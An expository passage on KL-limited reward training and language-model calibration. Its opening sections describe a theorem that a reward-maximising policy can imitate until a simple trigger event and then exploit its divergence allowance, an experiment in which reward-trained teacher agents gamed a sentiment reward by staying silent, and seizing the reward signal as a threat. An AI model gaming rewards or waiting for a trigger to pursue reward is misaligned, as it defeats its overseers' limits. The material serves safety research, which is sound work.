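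Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about how much a reward-maximiser can get away with in a new situation. It rests on three premises.

The first is that the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. It gives every computer program that could be generating the demonstrator's actions a starting weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, so shorter programs get more weight. It then updates the weights on everything it has observed. This is Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that no computer can run exactly.

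The second is that an event E has just happened for the first time and a short program can recognise it. The third is that a short program can also compute the reward.

Any program that fits the demonstrator's past behaviour can be altered to behave identically until E happens and then search for a policy with near-maximal reward. The alteration adds Δ bits to specify E, the reward function and a target reward, plus a fixed overhead for the search. The altered program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Both programs make the same predictions before E, so no amount of data from before E can change this ratio. When E happens, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the demonstrator now starting to maximise reward.

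A policy that does so diverges from the imitator by at most Δ × ln 2 nats over its whole remaining lifetime. If Δ is 100 bits, this is about 69 nats. The limit would allow this behavior even if the demonstrator would never act this way.

More training data hardly helps, because it can only make simple new events rarer, so that E takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a certain time step counts as a new event, and that event can be simple even if the step is very late, because some very large numbers have short descriptions. An agent could imitate the demonstrator until such an event without using any of its KL allowance, and then use all of it.

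To conclude from the theorem that any of this is harmful, we must also assume that near-maximal reward is bad, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral 8x7B, an open base model. A reward-trained agent wrote a teacher's lines, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent got a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a small sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each conversation was 256 tokens long. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They built this cap into the network because they had trouble tuning an ordinary penalty.

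The agents learned to say nothing rather than to be kind and encouraging teachers. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more replies. With 20 nats, the agent used most of them in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence and continuing used almost none. This agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the agent was silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

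Doubling the conversation's length without changing the total limit halved the allowed divergence per token, but silence remained about as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Developers should therefore consider a conversation's total divergence, because divergence at a single point can change everything that follows.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. If an agent always shows a behaviour whose frequency in the source is below e^(−10), or one in 22,000, its KL divergence from that source is at least 10 nats. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations collected for training has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you."

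### How far the argument reaches

This last step is a guess about Mixtral's training data, which included far more than well-conducted lessons. Badly formatted transcripts with empty lines may be fairly common there. If so, even a perfect imitator of that data would have allowed some of the same behaviour. The sample was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The researchers discarded one of the four runs at 10 nats because its agent had learned to get much less reward than the others.

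The experiment supports the claim that a simple, unhuman pattern can have low prediction loss under a real imitator. It doesn't support the claim that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Silence is a simple pattern whether or not it maximises reward, but a plan to deceive a company's staff and take over its servers might require a far longer description.

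Whether a limit excludes such a policy depends on numbers that nobody knows for real models. A limit of 20 nats is about 29 bits. If describing a new event, a reward function and a search procedure takes 1,000 bits, the theorem guarantees only that the policy requires at most 693 nats, so a limit of 20 might well exclude it. A neural network may also give such policies much less weight than Solomonoff induction does, or more.

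The theorem also proves only that a dangerous policy exists within the limit, not that training will find it. Huang and colleagues show that gradient methods can miss even a good policy that is easy to sample. I would still not rely on training to miss a dangerous one, since the Mixtral agents found their exploit fairly easily. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case. Two standard methods for training a model to write faster code converged on a copying shortcut, while the randomness of the model's outputs fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

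As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring divergence from a conservative imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. One reader of their paper on the forum LessWrong objected that such a plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another thought that rewards generalise further than behaviour, because people can recognise a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

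Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, try to make an agent safer by changing its beliefs about reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive a very large negative reward. Once it has earned consistently high rewards, it has little to gain from an untested scheme that might bring that negative reward, so it avoids new strategies and can defer to a mentor.

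## Why minimising log loss tends to produce calibration

Before selection or rewards are used to change them, a base model's probabilities are often informative, even if the model is far from its source, because training on log loss tends to make them calibrated. Claims to which a calibrated model assigns 70% probability are true 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability.

The expected calibration error measures how far a model falls short of this. Among the cases in which the model gives an event the probability v, r(v) is the fraction in which the event happens, and the error is the average of |r(v) − v| over all cases. If a model is 70% confident on half of its questions but right on only 60% of those, and calibrated on the other half, its error is 0.05.

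### Proper scoring rules

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster who believes an event has probability p gets the best expected score by stating p. Some scores that look just as reasonable lack this property. The table lists the expected penalty for an event with a true probability of 70%.

| Stated probability | Log loss | Squared error | Absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
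| 50% | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If an event happens 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% gives the lowest average log loss and the lowest average squared error. Average absolute error is lowest for a forecast of 100%, so a forecaster graded on absolute error gets the best average score by overstating the event's probability.

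Expected log loss is the source's entropy plus the KL divergence of the model from the source. The divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the source's, so the source's probabilities minimise the loss. Those probabilities are calibrated, but no trained model reaches them, so we need to know how well calibrated a model is when it only comes close.

### Excess loss limits calibration error

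Suppose the source answers yes to question x with probability p(x), and the model gives yes the probability v. The model's excess loss on this question is the KL divergence between these two yes/no distributions, kl(p(x), v). By Pinsker's inequality, |p(x) − v| is at most √(kl(p(x), v)/2). An average of square roots is at most the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the average of |p(x) − v| over questions is at most √(excess/2), where excess is the average excess loss per question.

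The calibration error can't be larger than this average. Among questions with the same v, r(v) is the average of p(x), so errors in opposite directions partly cancel. This gives

expected calibration error ≤ √(excess/2).

With an excess of 0.02 nats per question, the calibration error is at most 0.10. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires an excess of 0.0002 nats or less.

The bound also covers events in longer outputs, such as whether a program the model is about to write will pass its tests. The divergence for a yes-or-no property of a continuation is at most the excess loss on the whole continuation. So if that excess averages 0.02 nats over some set of prompts, the model's chance of writing a passing program is calibrated to within 10 percentage points on average over those prompts. If such prompts are rare in the source, their excess loss can be far above the average for the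 whole source.

### Calibration without a small excess

A model can have a small calibration error and still have a large excess loss. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a perfect forecaster would know which days. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but has an excess loss of 0.611 nats per day. Similarly, the uniform model of the repeated digits makes calibrated predictions at every position but has a D of 230 nats.

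The excess loss splits into two parts, and only one of them involves calibration. Over all questions with the same v,

average excess = kl(r(v), v) + average of kl(p(x), r(v)).

The first term is the loss from miscalibration. A forecaster can remove it by saying r(v) whenever they would have said v, without learning anything new about the questions. The second term is the loss from giving the same probability to questions whose true probabilities differ, and reducing it requires learning to tell those questions apart. The forecaster who always says 30% incurs only the second loss. It is plausible that a language model has also removed most of the first loss while the second is still large.

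### When no simple correction is left

Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions and right on 60% of them. Its log loss there is 0.696 nats per question, and replacing 70% with 60% lowers it to 0.673. If no such replacement lowers a model's loss, the model can't have an error of this kind. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a theory of when training produces calibration.

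Log loss is lowest on average only when a predictor states the true probability. For any loss with this property, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping of its stated probabilities lowers its average loss. A perfectly calibrated predictor can still have a loss far above the minimum, because this condition only rules out improvements from remapping.

Pinsker's inequality also covers models that are only nearly optimal in this sense. If the best remapping lowers the log loss by g nats per question, the expected calibration error is at most √(g/2). The earlier bound has the same form but uses the whole excess loss, which can be much larger than g. For example, g is zero for the forecaster who always says 30%.

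Local optimality guarantees calibration only if the possible corrections can differ at each level of confidence. Zucchet and Linderman's result about scaling the final layer also comes from local optimality, but scaling changes every prediction by the same rule. If no rescaling would reduce the loss, that guarantees only that average entropy equals log loss.

Minimising log loss doesn't always remove these corrections. Błasiok and colleagues show that logistic regression's predictions aren't always well calibrated, even though it directly optimises log loss. Their result contradicts the user guide for scikit-learn, a widely used software library, which gives direct optimisation of log loss as the reason logistic regression is well calibrated by default. In their example, yes and no answers are equally common. A measurement x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 3 if the answer is yes,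 and anywhere from −3 to 1 if it is no. The true probability of yes is therefore 0% when x is below −1, 50% when it is between −1 and 1, and 100% when it is above 1.

Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. By numerical calculation, the best curve gives yes a probability of 67% at x = 0.5, where the true probability is 50%, and 81% just above x = 1, where it is 100%. The curve's expected calibration error is about 0.12. Logistic regression could also fit a flat line at 50%, which is perfectly calibrated, but training picks the S-curve because its log loss is 0.42 nats, compared with 0.69 for the flat line. Logistic regression can't apply the remapping that would fix the S-curve's calibration, because the result would no longer be an S-curve of the permitted shape.

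Decision trees don't have this problem. A tree sorts cases into a fixed number of leaves and gives one probability per leaf, so remapping those probabilities relabels the leaves without changing the tree's size. If a tree has the lowest loss for its size, no remapping can improve it, so it is calibrated.

### Why neural networks might qualify

Neural networks can compute many remappings of their probabilities, but we shouldn't expect them to compute very abrupt ones. Yet a model can have a large expected calibration error that only an abrupt remapping would remove. Suppose half of all statements are true, and a model gives every true one a probability of 49.9% and every false one 50.1%. Its expected calibration error is 0.501, while a model that gives all of them 50% has an error of zero. The first model could eliminate its error by replacing 49.9% with 100% and 50.1% with 0%, but its output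 would then have to change by 100 percentage points over a difference of only 0.2 points.

Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gradual corrections. For log loss, these shift the model's log-odds, ln(v/(1 − v)), by an amount that depends on the log-odds, changes no faster than they do, and is never more than 4. A matching measure of error, s, is the largest possible average of (outcome − v) × weight, where the outcome is 1 or 0 and the weight stays between −1 and 1 and changes gradually with the log-odds. In the example with 49.9% and 50.1%, s is only about 0.0005. If g is now the most that a gradual correction can save, then

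2s² ≤ g ≤ 4s.

So if no gradual correction saves more than 0.0002 nats, s is at most 0.01. Conversely, if s is 0.01, no gradual correction can save more than 0.04 nats. A model is therefore well calibrated in this sense if and only if gradual corrections can reduce its loss very little.

Whether real networks meet this condition is partly guesswork. A few extra layers can compute a gradual correction, so if such a correction would noticeably lower the loss, a developer who competes on loss would probably have added the layers and retrained. Gradient descent may also find such corrections without extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues call this second idea speculative.

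A modified form of training, which minimises squared error plus a penalty of λ for each unit of complexity, provably limits calibration error if a gradual correction to the model's predictions adds at most one unit. No such correction can then reduce the trained model's squared error by more than λ, because the reduction would have outweighed the added penalty. The smooth calibration error is therefore at most √λ. Many researchers suspect that ordinary training behaves as if it had a similar penalty, but nobody has identified it.

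All of this concerns loss on new data. Earlier image classifiers often fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Many were badly calibrated. Large language models train on so much text, often in a single pass, that their training loss is nearly the same as their loss on new text. This probably explains much of why they are better calibrated.

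### Most network sizes work

We can make the argument about adding layers rigorous if we allow a few exceptions. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) does this for a stronger property, multicalibration, which requires calibration within every sufficiently large group of cases that a small network can identify, such as questions about chemistry. If a network with n nodes is miscalibrated on a group that a k-node network can identify, adding about k nodes can correct the error and lower the squared loss.

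The lowest loss that networks of size n can reach never rises as n grows, and it lies between 0 and 1. It can therefore drop by more than α over the next few nodes at only a limited number of sizes. At any other size, the network with the lowest loss has no error that the extra nodes could correct to reduce the loss by more than α. The theorem guarantees an error of at most √α at all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes.

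For example, with k = 1,000 and α = 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01 at all but about 10 million sizes. A developer who picks a size at random up to a billion nodes has at most a 1% chance of picking one of these exceptions. The result also extends to log loss. It applies to the best network of a given size and does not show that gradient descent finds a network that good.

### Whole answers, grouped by meaning

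Asked for the capital of France, a language model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one token doesn't measure the model's confidence in Paris. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups answers that mean the same thing. It defines a model's semantic confidence on a question as the total probability of the most likely group, estimated by sampling. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a semantic confidence of 70%, the most likely group contains the right answer 70% of the time.

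A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of a particular kind can lower its log loss. The correction multiplies the probability of every answer in the most likely group by a factor that depends only on the semantic confidence, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. This equivalence has been proved for any way of grouping answers, whether by meaning, language or length.

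The theorem is closely related to the yes-or-no case, because the correction leaves relative probabilities unchanged both within the group and outside it. It therefore affects the loss only by changing the probability that the answer falls in the group, which is a yes-or-no event. If a model is 70% confident and right 60% of the time, multiplying its odds by 0.643 lowers its confidence to 60% and again saves 0.023 nats per question. For nearly optimal models, Nakkiran and colleagues prove a bound that again gives a calibration error of at most √(g/2).

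A language model generates one token at a time, so it can make this correction only by adjusting its next-token probabilities. Let c be the factor for the group, and let g(token) be the probability that the answer will end up in the group if that token comes next. The corrected probability of the token is then proportional to

old probability × (1 + (c − 1) × g(token)).

The table shows the effect on the first token when c = 0.643.

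| First token | Old probability | Chance that the answer ends up meaning Paris | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 40% | 100% | 34.3% |
| It's | 25% | 80% | 23.8% |
| The | 15% | 67% | 15.2% |
| anything else | 20% | 0% | 26.7% |

Before writing anything, the network must therefore estimate which answer each possible beginning is likely to lead to. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the corrected probabilities given these estimates. The network only has to predict which answer it is likely to give, not which answer is correct.

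A developer can test this condition without knowing the correct answers. They can train a small add-on to the network to predict the group directly from the question, then check how closely its predictions match the groups of the answers the model gives. This tests only the prediction made before the first token, but that is probably the hardest one.

The condition seems easy to meet for a question such as the capital of France. It is much harder to meet if the model works through a long mathematics problem before answering, because it often can't predict its answer until it has done the working. In that case, the theory gives no reason to expect calibration. It also gives no reason to expect calibration from models trained on rewards, because reward training doesn't minimise log loss.

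### What is proved and what is conjectured

The full argument has three links, and only the last is completely proved.

| Link | Proved | Conjectured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If a model can predict its own answer groups, it can easily learn the corrections | A small circuit can compute the corrections from these predictions | Training can find such a circuit |
| A base model has no easily learned correction left | The best network has none left at most sizes | Large models trained by gradient descent have none left either |
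| With no correction left, the model is semantically calibrated | The whole link, in both directions | Nothing |

Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments support the argument as a whole, but they don't establish each conjecture separately.

The second link also depends on how common each kind of question is in the data. To be calibrated on trivia questions, a model must have no correction left on those questions, not just on text in general. If they made up one text in a million, being 70% confident on all of them but right 60% of the time would raise the average loss by only 0.00000002 nats per text. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that a model can be calibrated on several kinds of question at once if it can tell them apart, since a correction can then apply to one kind alone. A model can easily tell trivia from school mathematics, but it is less clear whether training would remove such a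 small loss.

The theory also assumes that the questions are typical of the training data. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, is not typical, so Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't be surprised to find models miscalibrated on it.

The theory is also limited to the most likely group. Full calibration would require the entire list of probabilities to be right. For example, among all questions where a model gives Paris 70%, Lyon 20% and Nice 10%, the answers would have to come out in those proportions. If probabilities are rounded to the nearest 10%, the probability of the most likely group can take at most about ten values, and each needs one correction. But with 1,000 possible groups, there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to divide the probability among them in steps of 10%, and each could need its own correction, which is more than any model could learn from data.

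### From calibration to other tests

Semantic calibration compares the model with the source on one kind of statistic. The same reasoning lies behind the result in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* about small yes-or-no tests of the k tokens after a real prefix. If a test flags the model's tokens more often than real ones, by a margin of α, a correction lowers the model's loss by at least

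α²n/4k nats per document of n tokens.

The proof starts with a single block of k tokens. Suppose the test flags a fraction p of real blocks and a fraction q = p + α of the model's. The correction multiplies the probability of every flagged block by e^(−α), then divides all probabilities by a constant Z so that they again sum to 1. Each flagged real block loses α nats of log-probability, and every real block gains −ln Z. The average log loss on real blocks therefore falls by −ln Z − αp.

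Since Z = 1 − q(1 − e^(−α)), −ln Z is at least q(α − α²/2). The saving is then at least α(q − p) − qα²/2, which is at least α²/2. For example, if the test flags 10% of real blocks and 20% of the model's, the saving is guaranteed to be at least 0.005 nats per block and is actually 0.009.

The blocks in a document overlap, so the correction can't apply to all of them. There are k ways to cut a document into consecutive blocks, depending on where the first block starts. At least one of these ways gives an average margin of α or more, and each gives at least n/2k blocks. Multiplying n/2k by α²/2 gives α²n/4k.

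This argument resembles a 1982 theorem by the computer scientist Andrew Yao, which the paper cites. Yao proved that if a small circuit can distinguish a source's bits from random bits, some predictor can guess the source's next bit better than chance. In both cases, a test that detects a difference can be used to improve prediction.

### Comparing two network sizes

A developer can benefit from this without knowing the test, because a slightly larger network could include the correction. The developer only needs to train networks of two neighbouring sizes and compare their losses. If the larger network's loss is lower by less than ε²/4k nats per token, no test of the permitted size has a margin above ε on the smaller network.

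The number of large improvements is limited. A model that gives every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability has a loss of 10.8 nats per token, and the loss can't fall below zero. With ε = 0.1 and k = 50, each large improvement lowers the loss by at least 0.00005 nats per token, so there can be at most about 216,000 of them. If the developer picks the starting size at random from a range of ten times that many sizes, the first comparison succeeds with a probability of at least 90%. Neither the number of sizes nor the size of the final network depends on the length of the documents. The size of the final network grows only polynomially with k, 1/ε and the size of the test.

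The network's running time is a much bigger problem. To compute Z and the corrected next-token probabilities, the network goes through every possible block of k tokens. With two possible tokens and k = 50 there are about 10¹⁵ blocks, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10²³⁵. Each further correction multiplies the work, so the running time grows faster than exponentially in k.

A better construction probably can't avoid this for every source. In the earlier example of a large number followed by its prime factors, a small test can multiply the factors and check that they are prime, but cryptographers believe that no fast conventional algorithm can find the factors. If they are right, a model can't both run fast and pass every small test on this source. The paper suggests that sources with more convenient structure may allow faster networks.

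The theorem covers only recurrent networks with the lowest possible loss for their size, and only short windows that follow real text. Such windows can miss failures that are common in long outputs. Suppose the model that can switch permanently to junk at any token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching per token. It switches within 50 tokens of a real prefix only 0.5% of the time, so no test of 50 tokens can find a margin above 0.005. But when the same model writes 10,000 tokens on its own, it switches in 63% of its rollouts.

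## Measured calibration before and after post-training

Base models are about as well calibrated as the theory suggests, and post-training usually makes calibration worse. How much worse depends on which kind of confidence is measured. Token confidence is the probability the model gives to a single token, such as the letter of an option. Answer-level confidence is the share of sampled answers that have the most common meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues call this semantic confidence in their theory. Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "90% sure". A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another.

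### Multiple-choice questions

When a question has lettered options, the answer is a single token, so the probability a model gives that token is its confidence in the answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models' probabilities for the letters closely matched how often each option was right. This held across the many tasks in BIG Bench, on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, and even on TruthfulQA, whose untypical questions fall outside the theory. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

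Calibration depended heavily on the question format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. When the same model instead had to judge whether a single answer was true or false, it was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

Kadavath and colleagues also examined a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. That temperature divides the log-odds between any two options by 2.5, so a confidence of 95% on a two-option question becomes 76%. RLHF had exaggerated the model's confidence but kept most of the information in it.

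GPT-4 showed the same pattern in 2023. On part of MMLU, the base model had a calibration error of 0.007, and post-training raised it to 0.074.

People normally use post-trained models in a chat format, which could itself worsen calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of the format from that of the training, using MMLU and six open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The base versions had an average calibration error of 0.062. The instruction-tuned versions had an error of 0.193 with the same plain prompt and 0.220 with the chat format, so the training accounts for more than 80% of the increase. Accuracy also rose, from 68% to 73%. The increase in calibration error varied widely between models. The error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama 3.1 model and from 0.06 to 0.42 for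 the smallest Gemma 3.

### Open-ended answers

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts calibration for free-form answers too, and they tested it in more than 650 evaluations. The models came from several open families, had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and included both base and instruction-tuned versions. Two of the four question sets were mathematical: GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly competition problems. The other two were TriviaQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA's factual questions were chosen to be hard for OpenAI's earlier models.

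For each question, the researchers drew 50 answers at temperature 1, after a prompt with five solved examples. The examples all gave their answers as a word or phrase, as a full sentence, or with step-by-step working, a style tested only on mathematics. They then compared answer-level confidence with how often the most common answer was right.

Estimating a model's confidence from fifty samples slightly inflates it. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, whichever answer appears more often makes up about 56% of the samples on average. This bias makes a perfectly calibrated model look slightly overconfident, so it can't explain why the base models did well on calibration.

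Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest. This differs from the multiple-choice results, where calibration improved with size, but it fits the theory. A small model answers fewer questions correctly, but it may still be able to predict which answer it is about to give.

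The instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated and mostly overconfident. A model has less room to be overconfident on an easier test. If it answers 90% of questions correctly, it can be overconfident by at most 10 percentage points on average, but if it answers 20% correctly, it can be overconfident by up to 80. A strong model's low calibration error on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that its confidence is informative. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error.

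Comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones doesn't reveal which part of post-training does the damage. For this, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B:

- the base model
- a version fine-tuned on example conversations with log loss (supervised fine-tuning)
- the same fine-tuned version after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses where one is preferred to the other

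The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, since only the DPO stage departs from log loss on text, but the comparison covers a single lineage. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that, on four-option questions, a DPO-trained model had the worst calibration of the versions it compared.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Step-by-step working made even base models miscalibrated on mathematics. They became underconfident, although the working also makes them more accurate. For example, suppose a model's working leads to the right answer 60% of the time on each problem, and its errors are spread across many different wrong answers. The right answer is then the most common of the 50 sampled answers on almost every problem, so the model's top answer is right nearly 100% of the time, but its confidence is only 60%.

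This also explains why taking a majority vote over several attempts works so well. And it means that the model misses a large reduction in log loss, about 0.5 nats per problem, that would come from raising the right answer's probability from 60% to nearly 100%. The network can't make that correction if it can't predict its own answer in advance.

The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself isn't the problem. Answering immediately made them less accurate, but it also lowered their confidence. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the competition problems. The overconfidence suggests that their samples often gave the same wrong answer.

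Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by training the add-on to predict a model's own answers from the question, for five Qwen2.5 base models in each answer style. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted well. The add-on predicted badly for step-by-step working and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers, and calibration was poor in both cases. The experiment has only 15 data points, all from GSM8K, and the step-by-step cases account for much of the pattern. But the smallest model's full-sentence answers show that the link is not just a difference between reasoning and answering directly.

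### Why reward training causes overconfidence

A simple example shows how rewards differ from log loss. Suppose a model can't tell apart a set of questions with two options, A and B, and A is right on 70% of them. If the model answers A with probability q and earns 1 for each correct answer, its average reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

This rises until q = 1, so the model scores highest by always answering A. Log loss is lowest at q = 0.7.

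A KL penalty only partly prevents this. If the base model answers A 70% of the time and the penalty has a weight of 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.4/0.5), or 2.2. The odds rise from 2.3 to 5.2, so the model answers A 84% of the time.

| Probabilities of A and B | Log loss, nats | Average reward | Average reward minus 0.5 × KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.611 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
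| 0.84 and 0.16 | 0.670 | 0.635 | 0.610 |
| 1 and 0 | infinite | 0.700 | 0.522 |

With a weight of 0.1, the model would answer A 99% of the time. Its answers would still be right more often than before, so accuracy can improve while calibration worsens.

The example also suggests why a single temperature could correct so much of the miscalibration in Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF model. With a penalty weight of one third, reward training raises a probability of 70% to 89% and one of 90% to 99%. A temperature of 2.5 brings these back to 69% and 86%. The correction works well, though imperfectly, because reward training multiplies the log-odds by a similar factor over most of the range. The RLHF model's rewards came from human preferences instead of correct answers, so the match in numbers is only an illustration. Kadavath and colleagues expected that more intensive reinforcement learning might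 distort confidence in ways that no temperature can undo.

DPO has the same effect by a different route. Its loss is itself a log loss, but one on preferences. As Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, point out, it depends only on how much the model has raised the preferred response relative to the rejected one since the start of training. Suppose every pair contains A and B, and the correct one is always preferred. A then wins 70% of the pairs. The loss is lowest when

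β × (increase in the log-odds of A) = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847,

where β is a setting that limits how far the model moves. With β = 0.5, the log-odds rise by 1.69, and the probability of A goes from 70% to 93%. With β = 0.1, it goes to 99.99%. The trained model is calibrated about which response wins, but its probability of writing A no longer matches how often A is right.

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tracked this sharpening during training. A model with a billion parameters was trained on 100,000 mathematics problems for up to 32 passes and rewarded for correct answers. Among problems it answered correctly at least once in 16 samples, the share of correct samples kept rising. But after about four passes, the number of such problems fell sharply. *EvoLM* did not measure calibration, but a model whose samples increasingly agree while it solves fewer problems is probably becoming overconfident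 on the ones it gets wrong.

### When the model states its confidence

Most users can't see token probabilities and won't draw 50 samples, so they would have to ask the model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested three ways of asking. In the first, P(True), the model judges whether a proposed answer is correct, and its confidence is the probability it gives to the token "true". In the other two, the model states its confidence as a percentage or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table shows the average calibration error of the six models on MMLU.

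| Measure of confidence | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the option's letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Even base models' stated confidences are poorly calibrated. One reason is that the researchers asked about each of the four options, three of which were wrong. If a model gives 90% confidence for every option, its error is 0.65, because only 25% of the options are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work that found stated confidence to be better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models. Asking about wrong answers is a harsher test, which may explain part of the disagreement.

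They also found that a model assigns higher confidence to an answer that appears to be its own. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation, then measured the model's confidence. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's part, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. One might have expected the opposite, since RLHF can also train models to agree with users.

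The researchers therefore suggest presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it. This needs no retraining and reduced the average calibration error by 0.10 with P(True) and by 0.26 with phrases. Some of the gain is automatic, because when three quarters of the answers are wrong, anything that lowers confidence in every answer reduces the error. The method may help less with answers the model chose itself, which are right far more often.

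Reward training can also teach a model to sound confident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the reward models used in RLHF, which are trained to predict human preferences, often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct.

A post-trained model may still contain the information it needs to state its confidence more accurately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in a base model's internal activations that corresponds to confidence. Adding this direction to the activations of the instruction-tuned version changed its stated confidence in all three model families tested, so post-training had not erased the base model's signal. The paper suggests that the post-trained model may fail to use the signal when it states a number, but an experiment that alters the activations from outside can't establish this.

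### Repairing calibration after training

Since base models are usually calibrated, some methods use them as a reference to correct the calibration of post-trained models. *BaseCal* (2026) describes an earlier method that chooses the temperature at which a post-trained model's probabilities best match those of its base model. This method requires questions but not their correct answers. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also uses the base model to correct its post-trained version. Outsiders can't use either approach when a company doesn't release the base model.

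A developer can also go back to training with log loss. Xie and colleagues took Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose training had ended with reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on the same data from seven question sets. Four sets had fixed answer options, so the researchers used token confidence. For the other three, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table gives the average error for each group.

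| Further training | Accuracy | Calibration error, fixed options | Calibration error, Yes/No check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.2% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Log loss | 82.0% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Log loss nearly removed the calibration error. Xie and colleagues write that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but their numbers only partly support this. Calibration error fell slightly under both, which they attribute to the higher accuracy. DPO did make the model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.81 to 0.79, while log loss raised it to 0.88. Since the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, the experiment is better evidence that log loss can repair calibration than that training on rewards destroys it.

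For the mathematics problems, the researchers trained the model on its own correct solutions instead of the dataset's. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 92.5% to 94.6% with the model's own solutions, but fell to 83.1% with the dataset's.

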